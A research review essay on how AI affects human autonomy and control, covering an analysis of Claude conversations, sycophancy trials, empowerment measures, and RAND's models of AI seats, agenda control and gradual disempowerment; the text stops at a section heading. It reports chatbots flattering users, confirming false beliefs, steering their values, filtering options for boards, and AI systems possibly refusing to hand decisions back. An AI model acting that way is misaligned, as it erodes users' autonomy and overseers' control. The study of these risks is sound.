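Suppose the translator has also let an AI write all her difficult personal messages for a year, such as an apology to her sister or a refusal to lend a friend money. A withdrawal test might show that she can still write such messages herself, but it wouldn't show whether the ones she sent expressed what she thinks and cares about. That matters for her autonomy even if she writes as well as ever.

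### Beliefs, values and actions

Sharma and colleagues describe three ways an AI can weaken someone's control over her own life. She may come to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't her own, or act against her values. The public comment that misstated someone's view of a forest is an example of the third. An AI might cause the first by convincing the same person that the forest is only degraded scrubland, or the second by pressuring her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above nature.

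They call this situational disempowerment because it concerns how well a person understands and responds to her situation, however few options she has. A prisoner can be empowered in this sense, and a millionaire can fail to be. (Other researchers use "empowerment" for a measure, in bits, of how strongly someone's actions can determine what happens.)

All three could happen to the translator. She might come to believe that her sister meant to hurt her, or that standing up for herself matters more than making peace, or she might send a colder message than she intended. A researcher could check the first belief by asking the sister. To check the other two, he would need to know what the translator values, and people rarely tell a chatbot that explicitly.

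### Rating 1.5 million conversations

For this reason, Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm. They compare it to a visit to the doctor. The doctor controls the treatment and much of what the patient knows about his illness, so she could disempower him, but no harm results if she acts in what he considers his best interest.

The researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, started with about 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's Claude models from one week in December 2025. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each of the three kinds of distortion. For value judgements, occasionally asking Claude's opinion counted as mild, regularly letting it decide what was right or wrong counted as moderate, and systematically handing over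 moral judgement counted as severe.

Where the potential was moderate or severe, the model also checked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message they had sent or acting on a false belief. The table combines the paper's figures with the severe rates from Anthropic's summary of the paper.

| What may be distorted | Severe potential | Moderate or severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
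|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% | 0.48% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | 0.048% | 0.53% | None found |
| Actions | 0.017% | 0.88% | 0.018% |

The last column amounts to roughly 720 conversations for beliefs and 270 for actions. Signs of actual distortion appeared in about one in ten conversations with at least moderate potential for false beliefs, and in about one in fifty with at least moderate potential for distorted actions. The percentages are small, but at the same rates, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs.

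The severe rates are less certain than they look. The researchers checked the model's ratings against human ones, and over 95% were within one level of each other on a four-level scale. But this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. If the model had wrongly rated 2% of the moderate conversations about actions as severe, those mistakes alone would account for every severe case.

### Where it happens and what people ask for

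Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those about health or society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. An average over all conversations is therefore a poor measure of the risk to someone who mainly asks about her family.

In most cases, users asked Claude directly whether they were in the wrong or what to write, and they seldom argued with the answer. False beliefs usually began as a user's own suspicion, which Claude confirmed and the user then built on. In cases involving value judgements, Claude often judged people it knew only from the user's account, for example by calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". In cases involving actions, Claude most often wrote a complete script for the user. Some users asked for romantic messages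 50 to 100 times in one conversation, and Claude also told them how many hours to wait before sending each one.

Some of them regretted it. In one group of about 50 cases, people sent messages that Claude had written or coached, mostly to partners, former partners and relatives, and many then wrote things like "it wasn't me". These cases are the closest in the data to the translator's. People who were happy with such a message had little reason to return and report it, so we can't tell from these cases how often regret follows.

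### Higher ratings and a rising trend

Claude users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average in conversations with signs that the user had acted against their own values. This is partly an effect of the method, because the model counted regret as one of those signs. People who had adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

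Companies use ratings like these to train their models, so they could reward answers that users later regret. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training. On 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies, selecting the answers it scored highest did not much change how common such replies were.

In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Personal topics also became more common, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the rate rose within those topics too. New Claude models came out around the time of the sharp rise, though the increase was spread over months. People may have grown more willing to confide in an AI. Or fewer people may have complained about simple failures as the models improved, which would make other conversations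 a larger share of the sample. The researchers could not tell which of these explanations was right.

Newer models may also behave differently. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that people asked what they should do in their own lives in about 6% of conversations from March and April 2026. Claude was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with or praised the user too readily, in 9% of these conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic then trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on invented relationship problems, and its rate of sycophancy in relationship advice was half that of the previous version. Anthropic doesn't credit the new training data with the whole improvement, because so much else changed between the two versions.

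### What a single conversation leaves out

Sharma and colleagues regard their counts of actual harm as a lower bound, since someone who regrets a decision may never tell the chatbot. This probably explains why they found no distorted value judgements. A case would have shown up in the data only if the person had noticed within the same conversation that her judgement was no longer her own.

Some of the counts could also be too high. The beliefs at stake were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling. If the translator says her sister is manipulative and Claude agrees, the model rating the conversation has no more information about the sister than Claude does. It can detect that Claude was too confident, but not whether the translator was wrong.

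A transcript also can't show what would have happened without the AI. The translator might have asked a friend who gave worse advice, or never have apologised. Only 22% of the people who sought guidance from Claude mentioned turning to any other source of support. Anthropic proposes interviewing people afterwards to find out what they did.

### Following the same people over time

Two later trials followed people over several conversations. In the longer one, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

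People with the sycophantic AI ended up nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They also reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. They were slightly less satisfied with their social life than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale), although they spent as much time with other people. They were no more certain of their views and no less open to being wrong. These comparisons are between two kinds of AI, so they show the effect of sycophancy, not of using AI in general.

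In the other trial, reported in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed their relationships with one of three versions of an AI every day for five days. In all three groups, people became slightly more receptive to the AI's advice each day. By the end, they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. In two of the groups, they had also become less comfortable asking other people than they were at the start. The trial had no group without an AI, so some of these changes could come from answering questions about relationships every day.

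The two trials suggest that habits of asking for advice can shift within days or weeks, before people have had much chance to see how the advice turns out. Neither trial tested whether people's values had changed.

### Whether chosen deference is a loss

The translator might reply that she has lost nothing, since she used to put off apologies for months and now she sends them. The philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin proposed that autonomy depends on what a person endorses on reflection. If they are right, and she has thought about the arrangement and wants it, then she is exercising her autonomy when she defers to the AI, as she would be if she hired an accountant.

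Many regular users would agree with her. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed 51 people in the US, Germany and Singapore who used chatbots every day. Participants most often reported feeling more able to shape their lives. One woman said AI had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. Another, who used it to draft her emails at work, said colleagues had noticed that she now spoke differently, and she was pleased with the change. Some participants also worried about becoming dependent, and the researchers warn that feeling more capable may not give people real or lasting power over their lives.

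Another argument is that nobody forms judgements alone. Philosophers who write about relational autonomy, such as Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, argue that people develop and exercise autonomy through their relationships with others. The translator learned how to apologise from her parents, and before she had an AI she might have shown a draft to a friend. If that help didn't make the apology less hers, help from an AI doesn't necessarily make it less hers either.

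But this view doesn't approve of every kind of dependence. Some of its defenders hold that a relationship can undermine a person's autonomy even when the person accepts it. A good friend may know the sister too, and may refuse to help with an unfair message. An AI that readily takes the user's side is less likely to refuse. When Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues let 500 people try three styles of AI, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, often because it seemed to understand them best. The relational argument therefore supports the translator's arrangement if the AI questions her and she still talks to people who do.

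The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave a more radical reason to doubt that relying on a tool is a loss. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), they imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there, just as someone else would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what it says. They add, less firmly, that he consciously endorsed each entry in the past.

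An AI that stores the translator's own notes about her sister could meet these conditions. A new apology written by the AI fits them less well, because it contains judgements she has never considered, and the company behind the AI can change how it writes overnight. Even if the AI did count as part of her mind, that wouldn't make its judgements authentic. A smoker's craving arises in his own brain, and he can still reject it as a desire he doesn't want to be moved by. The extended mind addresses worries about lost ability better than worries about whose values guide a decision.

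### Why endorsement may not be enough

The main objection is that the AI may have shaped the translator's approval of it. Buijsman and colleagues argue that we need to know how a person came to hold her values, as well as whether a decision fits the values she holds at the time. They describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model biased to one side. The participants' texts and the opinions they gave afterwards leaned towards the model's side. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it contradicted that view.

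Something similar could happen to the translator if the AI's drafts regularly put setting boundaries ahead of making peace. After a year of reading and sending them, she may judge each new draft by that standard and find it excellent. Her approval would then not be evidence that the drafts express values she held before she used the AI, or would have reached on her own.

This may be true of people like her, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because it measured opinion on only one topic, soon afterwards, and used a deliberately biased model. The objection is also too broad if it means that any outside influence makes a value inauthentic, since parents, friends and novels shape people's values too. Buijsman and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring only that a person be able to notice the change. By that test, the woman whose colleagues noticed her new way of speaking is in a better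 position than a translator whose idea of a good apology has shifted without anyone remarking on it.

Another objection is that she may no longer be able to stop, and consent given a year ago counts for little if she can't withdraw it. To withdraw it, she needs to recognise when a draft misrepresents her and have some way of handling the matter without the AI. She doesn't need to write well, since she could phone her sister instead. Buijsman and colleagues think lost competence is usually easier to notice and repair than altered values. Someone who finds she can't write an apology can practise, but if her values have shifted, she may see nothing to repair.

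Both objections show that the translator's choice to defer doesn't settle whether she keeps her autonomy, but neither shows that choosing to defer is a loss in itself. Her arrangement is compatible with her autonomy if it meets three testable conditions: her values have not drifted unnoticed towards the AI's, she would still approve of the arrangement after stepping back from it, and she can change it.

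### What a measure of autonomy would need

To find out whether people's values have shifted, researchers need a record of those values from before people started using the AI. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, participants filled in a standard questionnaire about their basic values, and the researchers used the answers to create AI advisers that did or didn't share those values. A general questionnaire may miss a change in how someone handles quarrels, so adding concrete cases would help.

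Say the translator reads descriptions of ten family conflicts and decides, without the AI, whether to make peace or stand firm in each. At the start she chooses peace in eight, while the AI's drafts favor peace in three. A year later she chooses peace in five. She has moved three cases closer to the AI, but people also change for other reasons. If similar people who didn't use the AI dropped from eight to seven on average, that leaves about two cases to explain, and for one person a difference of two could easily be chance. To show that the AI caused the shift, researchers would need to randomly assign many people to use it or not.

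Even then, a shift would not prove a loss of autonomy. The translator may have decided, after thinking it over, that she used to give in too easily. Stable values don't prove autonomy either, because someone can keep her values and still send messages that go against them. So a measure of autonomy also has to cover what she endorses.

The thumbs-up data suggest that asking her straight after a conversation isn't enough. Researchers could show her some of the messages a month later, after a few weeks without the AI, and ask whether they said what she meant. They should mix in messages she wrote herself, because people regret those too. They should also ask once before her sister replies, since a warm or angry answer will affect how she sees the message.

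The translator could judge better if she also knew how the system works. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) had people chat with an AI companion for a month, then revealed its inner workings to them step by step in an interview. A similar interview could show the translator that her AI favours standing firm. If she still approved of the messages after learning this, her approval would mean more than it did before.

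The best evidence of whether a translator can revise her arrangement with an AI is what she does. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends checking whether users understood the purpose of a recommendation, considered real alternatives and could decline or change it. *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026) proposes recording, for each decision that involves values, whether the person took up the AI's guidance voluntarily, directed the work by their own goals and evaluated the result before adopting it. Suppose the translator freely chose to use the AI for 20 messages, told it what she wanted to convey in 12 of them, and also checked the draft in 6 of those 12. She met all three conditions for 6 of the 20 messages, or 30%.

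Such a record would show what she usually does, which may be less than she can do. Researchers could test her ability by giving her a practice draft that misstates her position, to see whether she catches it, and by asking her to handle one difficult matter without the AI. Buijsman and colleagues suggest building some of this into the software as "positive friction", small interruptions that prompt reflection, though they acknowledge that such interruptions need more testing. For example, the AI might ask what she wants her sister to understand before it writes anything.

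Researchers would have to repeat these tests, because a person can come to delegate more over time. The translator began by handing over difficult messages, and a year later the AI may be writing her birthday greetings too. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people which everyday tasks they would hand to AI agents, but only in imagined situations, and it calls for long-term studies of whether people keep to their limits once delegation has gone well. If the translator's limits change, researchers can ask her whether she decided to change them.

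## How much people's choices still change the outcome

The translator may set every goal herself and still have little effect on what happens. A publisher's AI might rewrite her work before anyone reads it, or a board she sits on might always vote for whatever its software recommends. Testing her skill or asking about her values would not reveal this. Researchers have proposed formal measures of how far people's choices determine outcomes, both for individuals and for groups that decide together.

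### Control in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted one measure that would cover advantages as different as sugar near a bacterium, rank among chimpanzees and money in a bank account. They argued that all of these give their owner more options. Counting possible actions would not capture this, since different actions can lead to the same result and the same action can lead to different results. They therefore used mutual information, which shows how much someone's actions reveal about what happens next:

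mutual information = uncertainty about the later state − uncertainty left once the action is known

Empowerment is the highest mutual information possible between a person's actions and the resulting state. Its unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show that if outcomes don't depend on chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states a person can reach.

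Suppose the translator can translate a novel in four styles, and her publisher prints whatever she sends. Her four choices lead to four different books, so she has 2 bits of empowerment over the printed text. Then the publisher starts running every manuscript through an AI editor, which turns her literal and archaic versions into one house style and her plain and free versions into another. She still has four choices, but they lead to only two books. If she picks each style equally often, her empowerment is 1 bit.

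Empowerment can be less than 1 bit even when two outcomes are equally likely. If the AI editor ignored her manuscript's style and picked a house style at random, the same two books would appear equally often, but her empowerment would be 0 because her choice wouldn't affect which one appeared.

The original definition of empowerment also requires that people be able to perceive their effect. Klyubin and colleagues point out that you may be able to make a neuron in your brain fire. A neurosurgeon could observe this, but you will never know you have this control if you never perceive the result. By this standard, a translator who never sees the printed book has no empowerment over it. This matters for people who hand whole tasks to AI agents and don't look at the results. Some later versions of the measure count states of the world whether or not the person observes them.

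### Potential and actual control

Empowerment measures what someone could bring about, regardless of what they usually do. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant called effective empowerment, which is the mutual information calculated from the choices people actually make. If the translator uses each of her four styles equally often and the publisher prints what she sends, both measures equal 2 bits. If she uses one style for 70% of her books and each of the others for 10%, her effective empowerment is about 1.36 bits. If she always uses the same style, it is 0, although she could still choose any of the four.

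A low value for effective empowerment is ambiguous. A writer whose prose is always plain may have stopped thinking about style, or may love plain prose and choose it every time. Yang and colleagues describe two agents locked in separate rooms, one with a key, and say that the one with the key has more effective empowerment even if it never leaves. Strictly speaking, that is true of empowerment but not of effective empowerment, which counts the key only if the agent sometimes uses it.

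AI can also increase what people can bring about. Suppose an assistant lets the translator produce eight styles, including her original four, which gives her 3 bits of control. A year later the assistant stops working, and she finds that she can still write well in only two styles, or 1 bit. Her withdrawal loss is 2 bits. The assistant had added one of those bits, and the other is control she had before she started using it.

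### Assistants designed to give people more control

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues used empowerment to design assistants in *AvE* (2020). Assistants usually guessed a person's goal and helped with it, which goes wrong if the guess is wrong. Du and colleagues instead rewarded their assistant for widening the range of things a person could reach. In their example, a robot controls four doors. One is too small for the person and two others lead to the same place, so opening all four would give her no more control than opening one door to each of the two places she can get to.

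In a simulation, heavy blocks trapped a person in the middle of a grid, and an assistant either guessed the person's goal or maximised their empowerment. When the goal-guessing assistant had only two candidate goals and one was right, the person always reached the goal, in 2.57 steps on average. When neither candidate was right, the person succeeded only 55% of the time, because the assistant sometimes put a block on top of the real goal. With the assistant that maximised empowerment, the person succeeded every time but took 4.8 steps. An assistant that knows what someone wants can therefore help more efficiently by aiming at that goal.

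Du and colleagues had 20 people play a video game in which they tried to land a spacecraft with help from an AI copilot. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% with one that also tried to increase their control. Neither figure measures how well players could land without help.

The copilot that raised the success rate steadied the craft, and players said this left them with less control over the side thrusters. Although they had less control over each movement, they had more control over where they landed. When the researchers gave control too much weight in training, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which prevented her from landing as she wanted.

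More recent research applies the idea to language models. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) treats programming with an assistant as a series of steps in which the assistant suggests code and the person accepts or rejects it, then writes more. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates effective empowerment from text records of what an AI agent did and observed. This estimate measures the agent's control over its surroundings, however, and a capable agent could have a lot of control while its user has little.

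### Effects on bystanders

An assistant that gives its user more control can take control away from someone else. Yang and colleagues give the example of a manager whose AI keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for everyone else to organise their work. This can happen even if the AI has no goal of limiting other people and no information about the effect on them.

The researchers studied this in simulated 5-by-5 grids, each with a user, a bystander, an assistant, and boxes that could block people's way. The assistant learned to help only the user. The researchers then measured the bystander's effective empowerment over the next three moves and compared it with her empowerment when the assistant acted at random. Each row of the table shows how often the trained assistant left her with less empowerment than the random one, across 100 random layouts.

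| What the assistant could do | Assistant maximised the user's empowerment | Assistant inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Giving the assistant more power sometimes reduced the harm to the bystander. Among assistants that maximised the user's empowerment, those that could move any box did less damage than those that could move only boxes next to them, perhaps because they had more ways to help without getting in anyone's way. The ability to freeze the bystander for three turns led to the most harm when the assistant was pursuing a goal it had inferred for the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment-maximising assistant allowed for random movements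 by the bystander when it estimated the user's options, so it had less reason to freeze her.

In some layouts, the assistant stayed on the square that the bystander was trying to reach. In others, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no need to go there. She counts as disempowered in these layouts because an assistant acting at random would sometimes move the box by accident. But she would have been just as stuck with no assistant, so whether this is a loss depends on whether she had any claim to the assistant's help.

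The percentages also measure how often bystanders lost control, but not how much they lost. They come from simulated people who never changed their behaviour in response, whereas a real colleague would complain about the meeting rooms or book earlier. So we can't use them to estimate how often real assistants disempower anyone. Sharma and colleagues list harm to other people through AI-assisted actions as a question for future research on real conversations.

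Yang and colleagues also tested an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tried it in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. It increased her empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. An assistant that serves several people would need some rule for weighing their interests against each other, and a company selling it to one of them has little incentive to include the others.

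### What empowerment leaves out

Empowerment is hard to calculate outside small worlds. In a simple maze, a person who can move in four directions or stay put has 5 options per step and 25 possible two-step sequences. With no walls nearby, those sequences lead to only 13 different squares, so her empowerment is about 3.7 bits. A day with 100 such choices has around 10 to the power of 70 possible sequences. If chance also affects the results, the researcher needs to know how likely each result is after each sequence. Even for a video game, Du and colleagues had to use a stand-in, the spread of the spacecraft's final positions across ten random simulations.

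Researchers also have to decide which outcomes count as different. If they count every change of wording in the translator's novel, she has an enormous number of bits of control. If they count only whether the book comes out on time, she has at most 1 bit. In *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026), Csaky distinguishes control that matters for a task from control over distractions. A writing tool that offers 64 fonts adds at most 6 bits of control over the page, but it gives the translator no more control over what the text means.

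Another problem is that empowerment has no clear link to what people want to achieve. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure based on goals instead. For each goal a person might have, they estimate how likely she is to reach it, given how people really behave, with a discount for delay. They then combine the goals:

power = log2 of the sum of (chance of reaching each goal)²

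They recommend squaring the chances so that reliable control counts for more. If the translator could be sure of reaching whichever of four goals she chose, her power would be log2(4), or 2 bits. If she had only a 50% chance of reaching each one, the squares would add up to 4 × 0.25 = 1, and her power would be log2(1), or 0 bits. These figures ignore the discount for delay. A goal she could reach in theory but would never work out how to reach adds nothing.

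This approach also gives a way to compare the power of groups. Suppose the translator and a colleague have 2 bits each, and an assistant then raises the translator to 3 bits but lowers her colleague to 1. The sum is still 4 bits, so an assistant that maximised the sum would rank the two outcomes equally. Heitzig and Potham's formula for a population gives more weight to people with little power. With its inequality setting at 1, the pair's score falls from 1 to about 0.68. How strongly to penalise inequality is a moral choice, although the paper derives some limits on it from its assumptions.

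Heitzig and Potham's measure requires a model of how people behave and a list of goals they might have, and mistakes in either will distort the result. They deliberately count possible goals rather than people's actual ones, so their measure can't show whether the goals someone pursues are their own. This is the question of authenticity from the discussion of handing over judgements.

A simple rating is much easier to apply. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 conversations, uses a five-level scale that runs from the AI handling a task alone to the person being involved throughout. But the top level is for tasks in which the AI "cannot function without continuous human involvement". This describes how much the AI depends on the person, who might have to supply information constantly without having much influence on the result.

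### Who can decide in a group

Boards, committees and parliaments make many important decisions, and one person's choice rarely settles them. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, a US research organisation, propose a way to measure human control over such decisions. They draw on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters* (2023) sets out the economist Kenneth Arrow's classic framework, in which a society consists of voters, the alternatives they can rank, and coalitions, which are groups of voters. The mathematics does not require the voters to be human.

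A coalition is decisive if its members get their way whenever they all agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones and who belongs to them.

On a five-seat board that decides by majority, any three members can win a vote, so there are 10 minimal coalitions. The 5 groups of four and the full board can also win, which makes 16 decisive coalitions in total. The next table shows what happens to the 10 minimal coalitions as AI systems take over seats.

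| AI seats | Only humans | Humans and AI | Only AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

On a five-member committee that decides by majority vote, AI members can win without any human votes if they hold three seats, but not if they hold two. Across all possible three-member majorities, the average number of humans falls by 0.6 for each seat given to an AI, so a chart of that average would not show that a majority no longer needs a human once AIs hold three seats.

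Human control is already weak when AI members hold two of the five seats. If the AI members always vote together, the three humans can outvote them only by all agreeing, so the AI members need to persuade just one person to win.

The voting rule matters as much as the number of seats. If the board needed four votes out of five, three AI members could no longer win alone, but on a board with only two AI members, those two could block anything the three humans wanted. Moon and Boudreaux recommend considering a minimum human presence in any coalition that can decide the outcome in high-stakes areas such as democratic government and military decisions. The board could meet such a requirement by keeping majority voting and adding that at least two humans must support any decision. With three AI seats, both humans would then have to approve every decision.

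### Three ways to lose control of a group's decisions

Moon and Boudreaux call one path human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part in decisions. If the board shrinks from five humans to three because software now does much of the work, the smallest group that can win a vote drops from three people to two, although all the coalitions are still human. The table shows a different path, AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power of their own.

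The remaining path, agenda control, is the hardest to notice. The AI has no vote, but it influences which options the humans see. Suppose five people must choose between suppliers A, B and C. Two rank them A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. An AI system prepares the meeting and leaves out one supplier as unsuitable.

| Supplier left out | Vote | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| C | A beats B by 3 to 2 | A |
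| A | B beats C by 4 to 1 | B |
| B | C beats A by 3 to 2 | C |

The system can bring about any of the three results just by choosing which supplier to drop. Everyone still votes freely and honestly, and all 10 minimal coalitions still consist only of people. Most boards don't have circular preferences like these, but an AI that cuts 200 suppliers to three still has a great deal of influence over them. Members also can't object when the AI drops a supplier they never heard about.

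A board could check for this by occasionally having someone draw up a shortlist from the full list without AI, or by adding a few randomly chosen rejected suppliers to the AI's shortlist. If the board often picks a supplier the AI had rejected, the AI has been leaving out options that members would have wanted. A human assistant who prepares shortlists has the same kind of power, so the process should be compared with how the board worked before, not with an ideal in which members consider every option.

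In the end state of Moon and Boudreaux's model, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A board with five AI seats hasn't reached this state if the members vote independently, because there are still 10 minimal coalitions. If all five are copies of one model and always vote alike, the board has effectively reached it. A human dictator would also satisfy the definition, so the end state shows how concentrated power is. To know whether humans have lost power, we also need to look at who is in the coalition.

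### When people vote as the AI advises

Counting seats also misses people who keep their votes but do what an AI suggests. If three members of an all-human board always follow the same AI adviser, the adviser has as much control over the result as three AI members who vote together, even though a seat count still gives 10 all-human coalitions.

Measuring individual empowerment can also fail to reveal a loss of autonomy. Suppose the translator follows an AI's advice on which of her four styles to use, and the advice varies from book to book. Her choices still determine what the publisher prints, so her effective empowerment can be 2 bits even though she makes no stylistic decisions herself. If researchers treat the advice as part of her starting situation, they get 0 bits instead, because her choice is then completely predictable.

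*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) includes in its model the share of a person's behaviour that follows advice. Oberman defines a person's power as what she can guarantee for herself whatever the adviser tells her. If she follows advice in 60% of her decisions, only the other 40% are certain to reflect her own plans. Oberman proves that if the AI can recommend anything she could have done herself, following more advice never increases what she can guarantee and may reduce it.

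By this definition, she loses power even if the advice is excellent. Oberman defends this with a republican idea of freedom, that a person is unfree if someone else could impose their will on her, even if they never do. Someone who cares mainly about results may reasonably reply that she is better off following a reliable adviser. The model also leaves out people who use advice to form a different plan, such as a driver who infers from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and picks her own route around it.

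Majority voting can magnify the effect of advice. Suppose each of five board members independently follows the AI's recommendation in a certain share of votes. The recommendation is bound to win whenever at least three of them do.

| How often each member follows the AI | How often at least three do |
|---|---|
| 30% | 16% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 80% | 94% |

If members each decide for themselves a fifth of the time and follow the AI otherwise, the AI therefore determines the outcome of 94% of votes. This assumes that whether one member follows the AI is independent of whether the others do. If they tend to follow it on the same days, for instance when they are short of time, the figure will be closer to 80%.

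In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. A falling override rate may mean that a board's members have stopped thinking, but it may also mean that the AI has become more accurate or that its recommendations now better match the board's preferences. To find out, the board could hold a secret ballot before anyone sees the recommendation, much as experiments on advice record a first answer, and compare it with the final vote. If the two results differ in 12 of 100 decisions and the final vote matches the AI's recommendation in 11 of those, the advice has probably changed about one decision in nine. Boudreaux similarly writes down his own ideas before he asks an AI, because he worries he will accept whatever it offers. He also feels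 AI has increased his agency, since he can now build apps and simulations he never expected to be able to make.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking the make-up of decisive coalitions over years, because gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over society, can happen without any single step looking alarming. RAND is developing "agency audits" that would assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making. Such an audit would have to cover shortlists and voting behaviour as well as formal seats. Otherwise, a board made up entirely of humans would pass even if it always did what its AI adviser recommended.

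They also want organisations to check whether they could return decisions to humans. Boudreaux gives three reasons why this might fail: the AI systems in charge might not agree to it, people might have lost the necessary expertise, and removing AI from many connected decisions would be costly. On the five-seat board, taking back an AI seat requires a majority vote. If the AI members oppose it, the three humans on a board with two AI seats must all vote together to pass it, and the two humans on a board with three AI seats can't pass it at all. The board could prevent this by reserving that vote for its human members before it gives away the first seat. It would also need to let them practise deciding without the AI.

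## What each side contributes to the joint result

A person can have a lot of control over a result and still make it worse. A translator who overrules her AI on every page, for example, makes the text worse if the AI was usually right. To find out what each side adds, researchers compare three scores on the same task: the person's alone, the AI's alone and the score they reach together.

### Augmentation and synergy

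*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes human augmentation from synergy. In human augmentation, a person working with an AI does better than the person alone. In synergy, the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone.

In the earlier example of 100 renderings, the translator and the AI disagreed on 30. She was right at first on 10 of those and the AI on the other 20, and she ended up right on 19. If 60 of the 70 answers they agreed on were also right, she would score 70 alone, the AI would score 80 and the pair 79. The differences between these scores come from how she handled the disagreements:

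pair − AI = AI errors she corrected − correct AI answers she rejected = 4 − 5 = −1

pair − person = correct advice she accepted − right answers she gave up = 15 − 6 = +9

She therefore gains 9 points from the AI, but the pair does not achieve synergy. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves that a pair achieves synergy exactly when both of these differences are positive, provided that people never abandon an answer that they and the AI agree on.

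Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 analysis combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, human-AI pairs did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When the person was better alone, pairs beat the person by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better alone, pairs did 0.54 worse than the AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that most of the AI systems in these experiments were classifiers that predate today's language models.

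Generative AI has not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find experiments with generative AI, read them and extract the results. By October 2026, they had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI pairs did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in these the pairs did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

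The method may explain part of this shortfall. When a person and an AI are about equally good, the one with the higher measured score has probably been a little lucky, so the pair has to beat an inflated figure. The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models are older than the ones people use now. But newer models may not help pairs achieve synergy, because a stronger AI also raises the score the pair has to beat.

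A human-AI pair that does worse than the AI alone may still be the right arrangement, for instance if a person has to answer for the result. Comparing the pair with the AI alone also leaves out some valuable kinds of cooperation. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) notes that studies with a single-agent baseline exclude tasks that neither a person nor an AI could attempt alone.

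### Why pairs fall short of the AI alone

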